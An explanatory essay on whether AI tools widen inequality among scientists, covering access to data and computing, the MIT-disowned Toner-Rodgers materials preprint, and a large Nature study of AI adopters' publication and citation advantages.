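# Does AI widen inequality among scientists? What economists and metascientists have found

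## AI as a method of invention, and who can use it

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, draft papers, search the literature and predict the results of experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they use AI every day. Respondents estimated that it saves them just under seven hours a week on average, most of which goes back into research. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. Economists of innovation disagree about who benefits most, and so do researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how scientists work, win funding and earn recognition. Some expect AI to help people who lack assistants, money or fluent English to catch up, while others expect it to do most for scientists who are already ahead.

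Scientists are unequal in several ways at once. Within a single field, a few individuals publish far more than the rest. Senior scientists have permanent jobs, grants and students, which junior ones mostly lack. Native English speakers can write for the leading journals in their own language, while others have to spend extra time or pay for editing. Rich universities can buy equipment that poor ones cannot. Geneticists have enormous public data sets, while a historian may have a few boxes of letters. An AI tool can narrow some of these gaps and widen others. A chatbot that corrects English helps a junior biologist in Nairobi compete with a native speaker in Boston, but if the Boston laboratory also has a computing cluster, the biologist in Nairobi may still fall further behind.

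Even for a single gap, the answer depends on the measure. Suppose that two scientists publish 2 and 6 papers a year. If AI adds 50% to the output of each, they publish 3 and 9. If it adds two papers to each, they publish 4 and 8. The pair produces 12 papers either way, but the inequality differs:

| | Papers a year | Gap | Ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 and 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
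| AI adds 50% to each | 3 and 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 |
| AI adds two papers to each | 4 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It depends on shares, so it stays the same when everyone's output grows by the same percentage. In the 50% case, AI therefore widens inequality if it is measured by the gap in papers, but not if it is measured by the Gini coefficient. Both cases assume that both scientists use the tool. If only the more productive one uses it and gains 50%, the two scientists produce 2 and 9 papers, and inequality rises on every measure.

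An early lead can also produce further gains. Scientists who already have recognition tend to receive more of it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. A few extra papers this year may help a scientist win a grant, which pays for people who write more papers.

Most of the difficulty in the empirical work arises because nobody can observe how much a scientist who uses AI would have published without it. Researchers usually compare adopters, whose papers show signs of AI use by the study's chosen test, with everyone else. The results may reflect a selection effect, a difference that arises because adopters were already different before they used AI. One common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, assuming the two would otherwise have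 moved in parallel. If adopters go from 6 papers to 9 while non-adopters go from 2 to 3, the estimated effect of AI is six papers in a plain comparison of final counts and two papers under difference-in-differences. If the changes are measured in percentages instead, difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, since both groups grew by half.

Such comparisons work best when a tool arrives suddenly and matters much more to some scientists than to others. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Determining a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins.

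### Hybrid corn and deep learning

Much of the economic discussion starts from a distinction between a single new product and a method of invention, which is a research tool that gives a new way of making many discoveries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) applied this distinction to AI, drawing on Zvi Griliches's 1950s research on hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridisation gave breeders a procedure they could repeat to breed a suitable variety for each locality, and Griliches described its discovery as the invention of a method of inventing. A method of invention can also change what researchers try to do. Before hybridisation, breeders had concentrated on better techniques of self-fertilisation, and afterwards they largely turned to crossing.

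A general-purpose technology is a different thing: people use it across many sectors, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that take it up. The electric motor is a standard case. A technology can have either property without the other, and Cockburn and colleagues sorted the AI of their day accordingly:

| | Narrow use | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
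| Method of invention | Fixed algorithms for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The case for putting it in the last category is that it can make research cheaper in many fields. Much research is a search in which each attempt is expensive. A chemist who wants a new drug, for example, has to make or simulate one molecule after another. A network that predicts which molecules are worth trying makes the search cheaper, and it lets researchers attempt problems that were previously too expensive. The technique is useful in many fields because nearly every science involves classification and prediction. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict the biological activity of candidate drugs and then applied the same approach to pesticides.

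They argued that robots speed up laboratory work without changing how researchers make discoveries. They allowed for exceptions, such as space probes, and wrote that robots were "not (yet)" central to the way researchers innovate. That caution was wise, because in some laboratories software now chooses the next experiment and a robot carries it out, which makes it harder to separate speeding up the work from changing how discoveries are made.

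To test whether deep learning was spreading as they supposed, they searched a large index of scholarly publications and the US patent records by keyword. They found 95,840 papers from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 patents up to 2014, which they divided mainly into robotics, learning, and symbolic systems, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. After 2009, the number of learning papers outside computer science more than doubled within seven years, to just under half of all AI papers. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI papers were outside computer science. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, learning papers rose from 231 to 516 in medicine and from 271 to 970 in neuroscience, but fell slightly in mathematics, from 417 to 414. Patents shifted much less, with robotics keeping its lead and learning patents accelerating somewhat at the very end.

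This is decent evidence for half of the claim, that AI is a general-purpose technology. Such a technology would be expected to spread from computer science into fields like medicine and biology, and Cockburn and colleagues claim direct support for this hypothesis. Their keywords were rather crude, though. The list for learning included "decision-making" and "Logic theorist", a 1950s program from the symbolic tradition. The other half, that AI is a method of invention, remains open. A count of papers cannot show whether the biologists who took up neural networks were making discoveries in a new way or just using a better statistical package. In 2026, Codreanu and colleagues still write conditionally that if AI is a method of invention, it would lastingly accelerate productivity growth.

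### Open algorithms and private data

If deep learning is a method of invention, it matters who can use it, and Cockburn and colleagues emphasize access to data. The basic algorithms are public, and anyone may improve them. But a network's predictions depend on its training data, which firms can keep to themselves. If returns to data also increase with scale, whoever has the largest dataset learns disproportionately more from it. An early entrant then makes better predictions, wins more customers or runs more experiments, and collects still more data. Its lead may last for years, even if it holds no patents and its product does not become more useful as more people use it.

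They expected firms to race for this position and duplicate one another's work. Each sector would likely end up with separate private pools of data, and nobody could learn as much from one pool as from all the data combined. They recommended policies that encourage firms and public bodies to open their core data sets, and rules that give credit to people who contribute data. They thought the credit rules were necessary because academics also have private reasons to hold data back.

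All of this mainly concerns firms and research organisations. Cockburn and colleagues did not measure inequality among scientists, and an argument about companies competing for a market does not necessarily apply to professors competing for recognition. A professor, unlike a company, may gain citations by giving away a data set.

They come closest to the question in a few paragraphs on how research organisations might change. A newcomer without twenty years of specialised experience can in principle rent a trained model instead. Entry into a field may therefore become easier where data and algorithms are free, and harder where their owners restrict them. They also raise the possibility that AI would replace so many skilled technical staff that it would "break science" in some fields, by disrupting the career ladders that support long scientific training. That would hurt junior scientists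 everywhere, including those at the richest universities.

They also thought entry was still open at the time, since many newcomers were entering most areas where AI applied. Probably more than twenty firms were doing significant research on self-driving vehicles, and none was decisively ahead. They suspected that the hope of future market power had drawn so many firms in. If so, the number of entrants did not guarantee that competition would last.

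### Computing power and large models

Later economists identify computing power, as well as data, as a barrier. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, report that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China had around 15%. They also find that publications on AI and supercomputing have become much more unequally distributed among countries over the past decade, while the concentration of other research has stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Scientists can rent time on computers abroad, but many still seem to lack the computing power they need. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, cite a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art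 hardware. They also report that 5% of African AI researchers have enough computing power for complex tasks.

The models that scientists choose give a more direct test. In *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied foundation models, which are large pre-trained systems that users can adapt to many tasks. They collected the papers that cite these models and used the wording around each citation to tell whether a paper used the model or only mentioned it. Scientists mostly used small models, typically three to six years old. In 2024, nearly half of the models they adopted had fewer than 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while nearly three-quarters of the models built that year had a billion or more.

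Other authors often cite the finding that the median model built in 2024 was 26 times larger than the median model scientists adopted, up from 1.8 times five years earlier. The models scientists adopted also grew in those years, but much more slowly than the models being built.

The gap is weaker evidence of unequal access than it looks. Trišović and colleagues call the cost and technical difficulty of large models a plausible explanation, and these are no doubt part of the reason. But builders and scientists also want different kinds of models. Just over half of the models built were language models, while vision models, which tend to be much smaller, made up 65% of scientific use. A pathologist who sorts tissue images with an old vision model may lack the money for a larger one, or the old one may work well enough. The comparison is also between model builders and scientists as a group,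 so it does not show whether scientists at rich universities use larger models than scientists at poor ones, which the access argument depends on.

Among papers that use AI models, a tenfold increase in model parameters is associated with about 1.3 times as many citations and with publication in more prestigious journals. Trišović and colleagues present this as suggestive only. They adjusted for the year of publication, but a selection effect could easily produce the result, because a well-funded laboratory is likely both to run large models and to attract citations for other reasons.

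Whether scientists control the AI models they use may matter more than whether they use any. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that the Global South is not behind in using AI models off the shelf. Some of these models have open weights, so anyone can download and alter them. Others run only on their owner's computers, and scientists reach them through a connection called an API. Among papers from the Global South that engage with AI models, the share relying on API-only models rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any group of countries. China had the lowest share and the highest share of public funding. Scientists who depend on an API can lose access when the owner raises the price or withdraws the model, and others may be unable to repeat their work.

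Trišović and Sivaloganathan also cite Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, who concluded in 2024 that social capital, roughly the colleagues and contacts a scientist can draw on, matters more than computing power in determining who adopts AI. If that is right, a grant of free computing time will do little for a scientist who knows nobody able to help use it.

Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. They argue that AI lowers the language barrier, by making a polished English draft easier to produce, but reinforces the barriers of data and infrastructure. This seems fair, although they base part of the infrastructure argument on the 26-fold gap, which may reflect what scientists need as much as what they can afford.

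Spending inside AI companies suggests how wide the gap in resources between scientists could become. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, well above what most universities pay a postdoctoral researcher in a year. OpenAI's researchers build AI, so this figure doesn't indicate what a chemist needs, but it does show how much computing people use when money hardly limits them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, while use outside the company is lower and more uneven.

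AlphaFold is the main counterexample. Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold2 in 2021. That year, it also opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which grew to cover more than 200 million proteins in 2022. A biologist with an internet connection can look up a structure without training or running a model. In the 2025 count by Trišović and colleagues, AlphaFold2 made up 41% of all adoptions of foundation models in biology and 65% in chemistry.

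AlphaFold only partly fits the argument about data. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had contributed structures for half a century, so shared data did make the advance possible, as Cockburn and colleagues would have hoped. But a wealthy company made the advance, using computers and engineers that few universities could match, and everyone else's access depended on the company's choice to give the results away. In 2024 it restricted access to AlphaFold 3, at first offering only a web server with usage limits and releasing the code for academic use about six months later.

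Even when a prediction is free, testing it also costs as much as it did before. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses as the bottleneck moved from analysis to physical experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists automated laboratories, specialised instruments and technical staff among the requirements of advanced AI-assisted science, and reports that they are mostly in wealthy countries, elite universities and large companies. If two biologists download the same predicted structure, the one with the microscope and the technicians will probably be the first to find out whether it is right.

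## The materials-laboratory study that MIT disowned

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student in economics at MIT, had begun circulating it in November 2024 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. It had appeared to measure directly which scientists gain when an AI tool suggests more ideas than anyone can test. Because of MIT's finding, none of the preprint's claims count as evidence about AI or about scientists.

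### What the preprint claimed

Toner-Rodgers claimed that a large, unnamed US company had introduced an AI tool at random among 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory. Scientists would specify the properties a new material should have, the tool would generate candidate recipes, and the scientists would decide which to test. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation, measured by new prototypes. The same figures appear in the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in November 2024 and in the abstract of the version later posted on arXiv, a public preprint repository.

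The paper claimed that the output of the top researchers nearly doubled with AI, while the bottom third saw little benefit. Suppose that two scientists discover 2 and 6 materials a year, and that AI doubles only the second scientist's output. They then discover 2 and 12, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The reported gap was between colleagues at one company, ranked by their productivity before they used the tool. Even a sound study of this kind could not have shown whether AI widens the gaps between universities, languages or fields, or whether extra discoveries bring extra recognition.

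Toner-Rodgers attributed the gap to differences in skill at judging the tool's suggestions. He claimed that AI took over 57% of the work of generating ideas, so scientists spent more time evaluating candidate materials. The best scientists, he wrote, used their knowledge of the field to pick out promising materials, while others wasted resources on suggestions that failed in the laboratory.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tool proposes 100 compounds, of which 10 would work, and each scientist can test only 10. A scientist who chooses at random finds one good compound on average, while a colleague who can recognise half of the good ones finds at least five. But if the tool also ranked the compounds, and most of its top 10 worked, both scientists could test those 10 and get much the same results. On this argument, whether AI favours the ablest scientists depends on whether it leaves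 the difficult judgement to them.

The paper also claimed that 82% of the scientists surveyed reported less satisfaction with their work, because it had become less creative and made less use of their skills. It further claimed that the company dismissed 3% of its researchers at the end of the study period, mostly people with weak judgement. If AI had led to these dismissals, it would have affected who kept a scientific career as well as who made the most discoveries.

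### Why economists and officials believed it

The preprint appeared to avoid the selection effect, because if a company assigns a tool at random, the scientists with and without it should be alike on average before they start using it. Toner-Rodgers also claimed to observe materials, patents and prototypes inside a working laboratory, which would have been a more direct measure of research than a count of papers.

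His result also ran against what economists had found in other occupations. *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, a March 2025 report by the US Congressional Research Service, discussed the preprint alongside two studies of other workers. Danielle Li, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lindsey Raymond studied thousands of customer-support agents at a software company and found that agents with two months of experience and an AI assistant handled calls as well as agents with six months of experience and no assistant. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied software developers who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and found that the more recent hires at Microsoft gained more from it.

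The Congressional Research Service thought, reasonably at the time, that the results probably differed because the tools did. The customer-support assistant had been trained on the conversations of the company's best agents, so it could pass on their methods to beginners. The materials tool, as Toner-Rodgers described it, suggested candidate materials, and scientists had to identify the good ones. Anyone who accepted all three studies could conclude that AI helps weaker workers when it supplies expertise, and stronger workers when they need expertise to use it.

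Two of MIT's best-known economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", and David Autor, a labour economist, said he was "floored". Gizmodo recalled both remarks in *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*. The result did not simply confirm what the two already believed. The Wall Street Journal reporters Dugan and Lahart noted in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025) that Autor had hoped AI would let more people do work that now requires highly trained specialists, and that Acemoglu doubted it would raise productivity much.

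The preprint soon reached policymakers. Dugan and Lahart report that a witness cited it in congressional testimony in November 2024. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* on 1 April 2025 (Lagarde 2025). She used it, along with a study of running a business and another of investing, to argue that high performers benefit disproportionately when the work is complex. She concluded that inequality in the labour market was likely to increase even if AI mostly assisted workers rather than replacing them.

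### How MIT came to disown it

In the first challenge that Dugan and Lahart describe, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 with doubts about the paper's academic integrity. He thought the technology was too good for the date when the company had supposedly deployed it. He also knew of only two US materials companies, 3M and Corning, that employed so many scientists, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Companies often hide a commercial advantage, so secrecy alone proves little, but Elkan's doubts led the two professors to investigate.

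They took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential internal review in early February. The Congressional Research Service published its summary and Lagarde gave her speech before the outcome of the review was public. Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March.

On 16 May 2025, MIT stated publicly in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truthfulness of the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they were speaking out because the paper was influencing projections about AI and science even though no refereed journal had published it.

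MIT believed that only an author could request a paper's withdrawal from arXiv, so it directed Toner-Rodgers to do so. By 16 May he had not, and MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv then removed it, according to an editor's note that The Atlantic added to *The Scientist vs. the Machine*, a January 2025 podcast episode in which Toner-Rodgers had discussed the work. arXiv cited concerns about the validity of the data and incomplete requirements from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people.

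MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. Gizmodo reported that MIT had withdrawn the paper from consideration there, but MIT said only that it had contacted the journal.

MIT referred to "misconduct" and said the author was no longer at the university, but it withheld the outcome of its review, citing privacy law and its own policy. It did not say that the experiment had never taken place, or explain which parts of the data it distrusted.

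Corning and 3M have since told the reporters Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The reporters also compared earlier drafts of the paper. The April 2024 draft described 421 teams of scientists, with AI producing more than three-quarters of the ideas, while the September draft described 221 teams and put the share at 57%. A change that large in the description of a single experiment needs an explanation, though an author may have good reasons to drop teams from a sample.

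In January 2025 Corning had also filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, over the domain name corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it, and Corning won control of the name after he did not respond. The finding does not show what he used the name for.

Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. But he told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Even if the data are real, other researchers can't check them, because he never named the company.

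### What looked wrong to a materials scientist

On the day of MIT's announcement, The BS Detector, a blog whose author has a background in materials science, published a detailed criticism titled *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025). Part of the criticism was that few firms do research on this scale across materials as different as biomaterials and metal alloys, and that only a small fraction of the researchers at such firms work on discovering materials. The blogger could think of four candidates, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, but thought none fitted well. The blogger also found it odd that a company would run a huge randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to one student.

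The technical objections are more damaging, because they would apply even if the company existed. Toner-Rodgers claimed to measure each material's novelty by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. The blogger argued that such a score cannot easily cover several classes of material at once. A new alloy may closely resemble older alloys for reasons that don't apply to polymers, so the scores for different classes need careful adjustment before they can be combined. Toner-Rodgers described no such adjustment and gave few details of how he had carried out the technique, which is difficult even for specialists.

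The measure of quality had a similar problem. Toner-Rodgers claimed to calculate how far each material fell from its target properties, such as its refractive index, which describes how it bends light. But laboratories often care more about whether a material is durable, cheap and easy to make, and these qualities are hard to reduce to one number. Some properties also vary by factors of thousands, so they can dominate an average unless the researcher rescales them. If these objections are right, the claim that AI produced better and more novel materials would mean little even if the data were genuine. The objections matter less for the count of discoveries, which depends on whether the experiment happened.

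The blogger also found the results too clean. Discoveries, patents, prototypes, quality and novelty all improved, almost none of the results were ambiguous, and the dismissals at the end fitted the theory neatly. A large experiment can produce consistent results, so this is a reason to inspect the data but proves nothing. The blogger went further and concluded from the paper that the work was entirely fraudulent, while admitting that it would be embarrassing if a real laboratory turned out to have supplied the data. MIT has not confirmed the accusation.

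### What is left of the claim

The preprint's failure removes one apparent reason to believe that AI favours the ablest scientists, but nobody has shown that it does not. The argument about judgement still makes sense. Scientists in the survey described earlier reported a backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that choosing what to test matters. But the backlog does not show who chooses well, or whether AI will soon be able to choose for them. Evidence that leading scientists gain more has to come from real data, such as the studies of AlphaFold.

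Removing the preprint can also skew a summary of the literature too far in the opposite direction. The Congressional Research Service deleted it from its report in an update dated 16 May 2025 and explained why. The report's two remaining case studies both show less experienced workers gaining more, but neither is about scientists. Lagarde's argument still has support from studies of business and investing, but it has lost its only study of scientific research. The text of her speech on the European Central Bank's website has no correction, but Quanta Magazine added an editor's note to *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the preprint.

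IDEAS, an index that many economists use to find papers, still displays the abstract of Toner-Rodgers's preprint with no notice of withdrawal, only the words "revised May 2025". It lists two works that cite the preprint, one on AI and workers' movement between jobs and the other on AI and the energy transition, though such lists are often incomplete. A citation alone does not make a later paper unreliable. An author who only mentioned the preprint in an introduction can delete the sentence without changing the results, but one who used the 44% figure to forecast how fast AI will speed up science has to redo the forecast without it.

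## What 41 million papers show about scientists who use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined public records of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Their study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, appeared in Nature in January. Scientists who use AI published far more than others and received far more citations, but AI papers as a group covered a slightly narrower range of topics. The first preprint, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), reported the same pattern with rather different numbers.

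### How the study found AI papers

The papers came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI instead of applying it. They trained BERT, a small language model, to detect the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract. Their positive examples were papers from AI journals and conferences, and their negative examples were a random sample of other papers. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

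Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. Against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall, the share of AI papers that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. If this model's precision and recall were equal, one in eight of the papers it flagged would not use AI, and it would miss one in eight of the papers that do.

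The experts could only judge whether an abstract showed the use of AI, and many abstracts don't mention it. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) checked this in *When AI Meets Science*, using a different language model on about 348,000 articles from the journal PLOS ONE. They found AI methods in 2.1% of the articles based on the abstracts and in 7.6% based on the full text. Using the full text also produces false positives, so the true share is uncertain. Still, Hao and colleagues probably counted many AI users as non-users, including nearly everyone who only asks a chatbot to correct their English.

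Hao and colleagues' definition of AI also includes methods that few people would now call AI. The most common include support vector machines, which sort cases into categories, and principal component analysis, which dates from 1901 and condenses many variables into a few. Large language models appear only at the end of the period. About 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later, and the researchers got consistent results when they repeated the comparisons of citations and topics on these papers alone. Too little time had passed to repeat the analysis of careers, so their findings on careers are about older tools.

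### Adopters publish more and lead projects sooner

On average, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and receive 4.84 times as many citations. That works out to about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of their citation advantage comes from publishing more papers.

Hao and colleagues treated scientists as junior until they first appeared as the last author of a paper, the position that usually goes to the project's leader. They estimated that AI adopters take 7.33 years to reach that position and others 8.70, a difference of 1.37 years. The estimates come from a model in which junior scientists move up at a constant rate, 0.158 a year for adopters and 0.130 for others. Adopters were also more likely to lead a project at all (45% against roughly 40%), but the statistical support for this second result is weak. In four of the six fields,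 the reported p-values were only below 0.2, while the usual threshold is 0.05.

AI papers have smaller teams, and most of the difference is in junior members. The average AI paper has 1.99 junior authors and 3.58 established ones, compared with 2.89 and 4.01 for non-AI papers. Junior scientists who use AI may advance faster, while each project has places for fewer of them. This doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs overall, since adopters publish more papers. AI may also not be the reason teams are smaller, because computational projects may have needed fewer people even before AI.

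Citations are also more unequal among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for other papers. But these figures measure inequality among papers, not among scientists. Suppose two scientists each write one paper that receives 100 citations and one that receives none. The Gini coefficient is 0.5 across the four papers and 0 across the two scientists. A few famous AI papers could therefore raise inequality among papers without raising it among scientists, particularly if those papers have many authors.

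The estimates for individuals changed a great deal between the first preprint and the final version:

| | 2024 preprint | Nature version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Share flagged as AI | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| Adopters' papers a year, relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Adopters' citations a year, relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| Years sooner that adopters lead a project | 4.06 | 1.37 |

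During revision before publication, the estimated advantage in papers grew from 67% to 202%, while the estimated head start in careers shrank by two-thirds. Revision is normal, and all the differences kept their direction, but estimates that change this much probably depend heavily on which papers and scientists the study counts.

### One AI paper makes an adopter

In the published study, an adopter is anyone who has ever published an AI paper. This definition creates a bias even if AI has no effect, because prolific scientists have more papers that the model could flag. If each paper has a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, a scientist with *n* papers has a 1 − 0.9925ⁿ chance of having at least one. That is about 7% for a scientist with 10 papers and 53% for one with 100.

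The bias can be large. Suppose that half of all scientists write 10 papers and half write 100, and that AI helps nobody. The scientists with at least one flagged paper would then have written 89 papers on average, and the rest 40, so adopters would appear 2.2 times as productive as everyone else. The real bias may be smaller or larger, because AI papers cluster in certain laboratories instead of being spread randomly among authors. Authors also count as adopters even if they never used AI themselves, such as a doctor who supplied the tissue samples for one AI paper.

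A similar problem arises with chatbots. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses research that dates a scientist's adoption from the first paper a detector flags as AI-written. Scientists whose output is already rising are more likely to be flagged, and simulations in which AI had no effect produced much the same increase in output after "adoption".

Hao and colleagues tried to deal with the selection effect by matching scientists with similar early careers. They compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations until then but never adopted AI. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24.45% more citations a year. When they matched scientists by number of papers instead, the adopters published 9.61% more papers a year by that year. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern among scientists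 who started using AI in their fifth year.

These differences are far smaller than the 384% more citations and 202% more papers in the headline results. The figures are not fully comparable because the headline results cover adopters at every career stage, but most of the raw gap seems to come from differences that predate AI use. Even the matched estimate may be too high. The comparison group includes only scientists with no AI papers, which is more likely for people who publish little, so it may include too many scientists whose output later fell behind. Unrecorded AI users in the same group would lower the estimate.

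In Nature, Hao and colleagues write that the matched comparison suggests AI itself contributes to the advantage, but they acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between using AI and scientific impact. An increase of about 10% in papers is a more believable estimate of AI's effect on these scientists' output than a tripling, though neither is established.

### When an advantage for adopters widens inequality

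Suppose AI does increase a scientist's output by 10%. For the two scientists who publish 2 and 6 papers a year, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.3 if only the more productive one adopts AI, and falls to 2.7 if only the less productive one does. An advantage for adopters therefore widens inequality in this sense only if scientists who are already ahead adopt AI more often or gain more from it. The average gap between adopters and non-adopters doesn't show whether they do either.

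In the study, established scientists who write AI papers are younger on average than those who write other papers, which suggests that the most senior scientists have not been the main users of AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that rich countries publish the most AI research per person, but that AI makes up the largest share of national research output in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. Most of sub-Saharan Africa publishes little AI research for its population.

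Hao and colleagues found that AI adopters in North America and the Asia-Pacific region were less likely than other scientists there to stop publishing. The difference was much smaller in Africa and South America, where more scientists drop out. Women and Black researchers also had higher drop-out rates than men and white researchers, and the difference associated with adoption was smaller for them. If AI caused these differences, it would widen existing gaps. Hao and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they inferred gender and ethnicity from names, which is often inaccurate.

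### Do AI papers cover less ground?

AI could also widen the gap between fields, or between topics within a field, if it draws attention to some questions at the expense of others. To study this, Hao and colleagues used a measure they call knowledge extent. A language model, SPECTER 2.0, turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Papers on similar topics lie close together. For a sample of *n* papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the centre *c* is the average position, and the knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

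c = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

KE = the largest value of ‖pᵢ − c‖

The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, calculated the extent of each sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. The estimate in the first preprint was 4.96%, so it has changed much less than the estimates for individual scientists.

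The extent of a sample is a narrow basis for a claim about science as a whole, because a single paper at the edge determines it. However, Hao and colleagues also found AI papers more concentrated when measured by entropy, which reflects how all the papers are spread out. The language model also processes the wording of abstracts, so common phrases such as "neural network" may place AI papers closer together even when their subjects differ. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help to rule this out.

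The larger problem is that the study compares AI papers with other papers, not with what scientists would have studied without AI. If AI papers add to the research that scientists would have done anyway, no topic gets less research. The abstract's claim that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, meaning how often papers that cite the same work cite one another. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in 9 of those pairs, the engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cite AI work, which in this example would mean about 7 pairs instead of 9. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scientists crowd around popular AI papers without building on each other's work. A less worrying explanation is that papers citing the same AI work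 may have less in common. They cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than papers that cite the same non-AI work, and a geneticist and a radiologist who use the same algorithm have little reason to cite each other.

Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to scientists using AI where data are plentiful. Across 1,883 topics, the share of AI papers was higher where titles and abstracts mentioned data more often. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 in the deep-learning years and 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and funding had almost no correlation with AI use. But data cannot be the whole explanation, because AI papers were still more concentrated when topics with similar amounts of data were compared.

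This matters for inequality because scientists cannot easily switch research questions. Hao and colleagues give research on the origins of natural phenomena as an example of work where data are necessarily scarce. Someone who has spent twenty years on such a question may be unable to use AI much, and will look less productive than colleagues who can. If universities and funders reward papers and citations without allowing for this, the gap will grow. But Hao and colleagues did not follow the careers of scientists with data-poor questions, so this is a prediction.

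Other large studies have mixed results. Castro-Torres and colleagues classified more than 227 million scholarly works and found that in most fields, the five most common topics' share was about 20 percentage points higher among AI works than among other works. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers are more likely to combine ideas in new ways and to introduce new terms. These findings are compatible, since a thousand papers could each be the first to apply a neural network to a particular kind of medical scan and still all be about medical scans.

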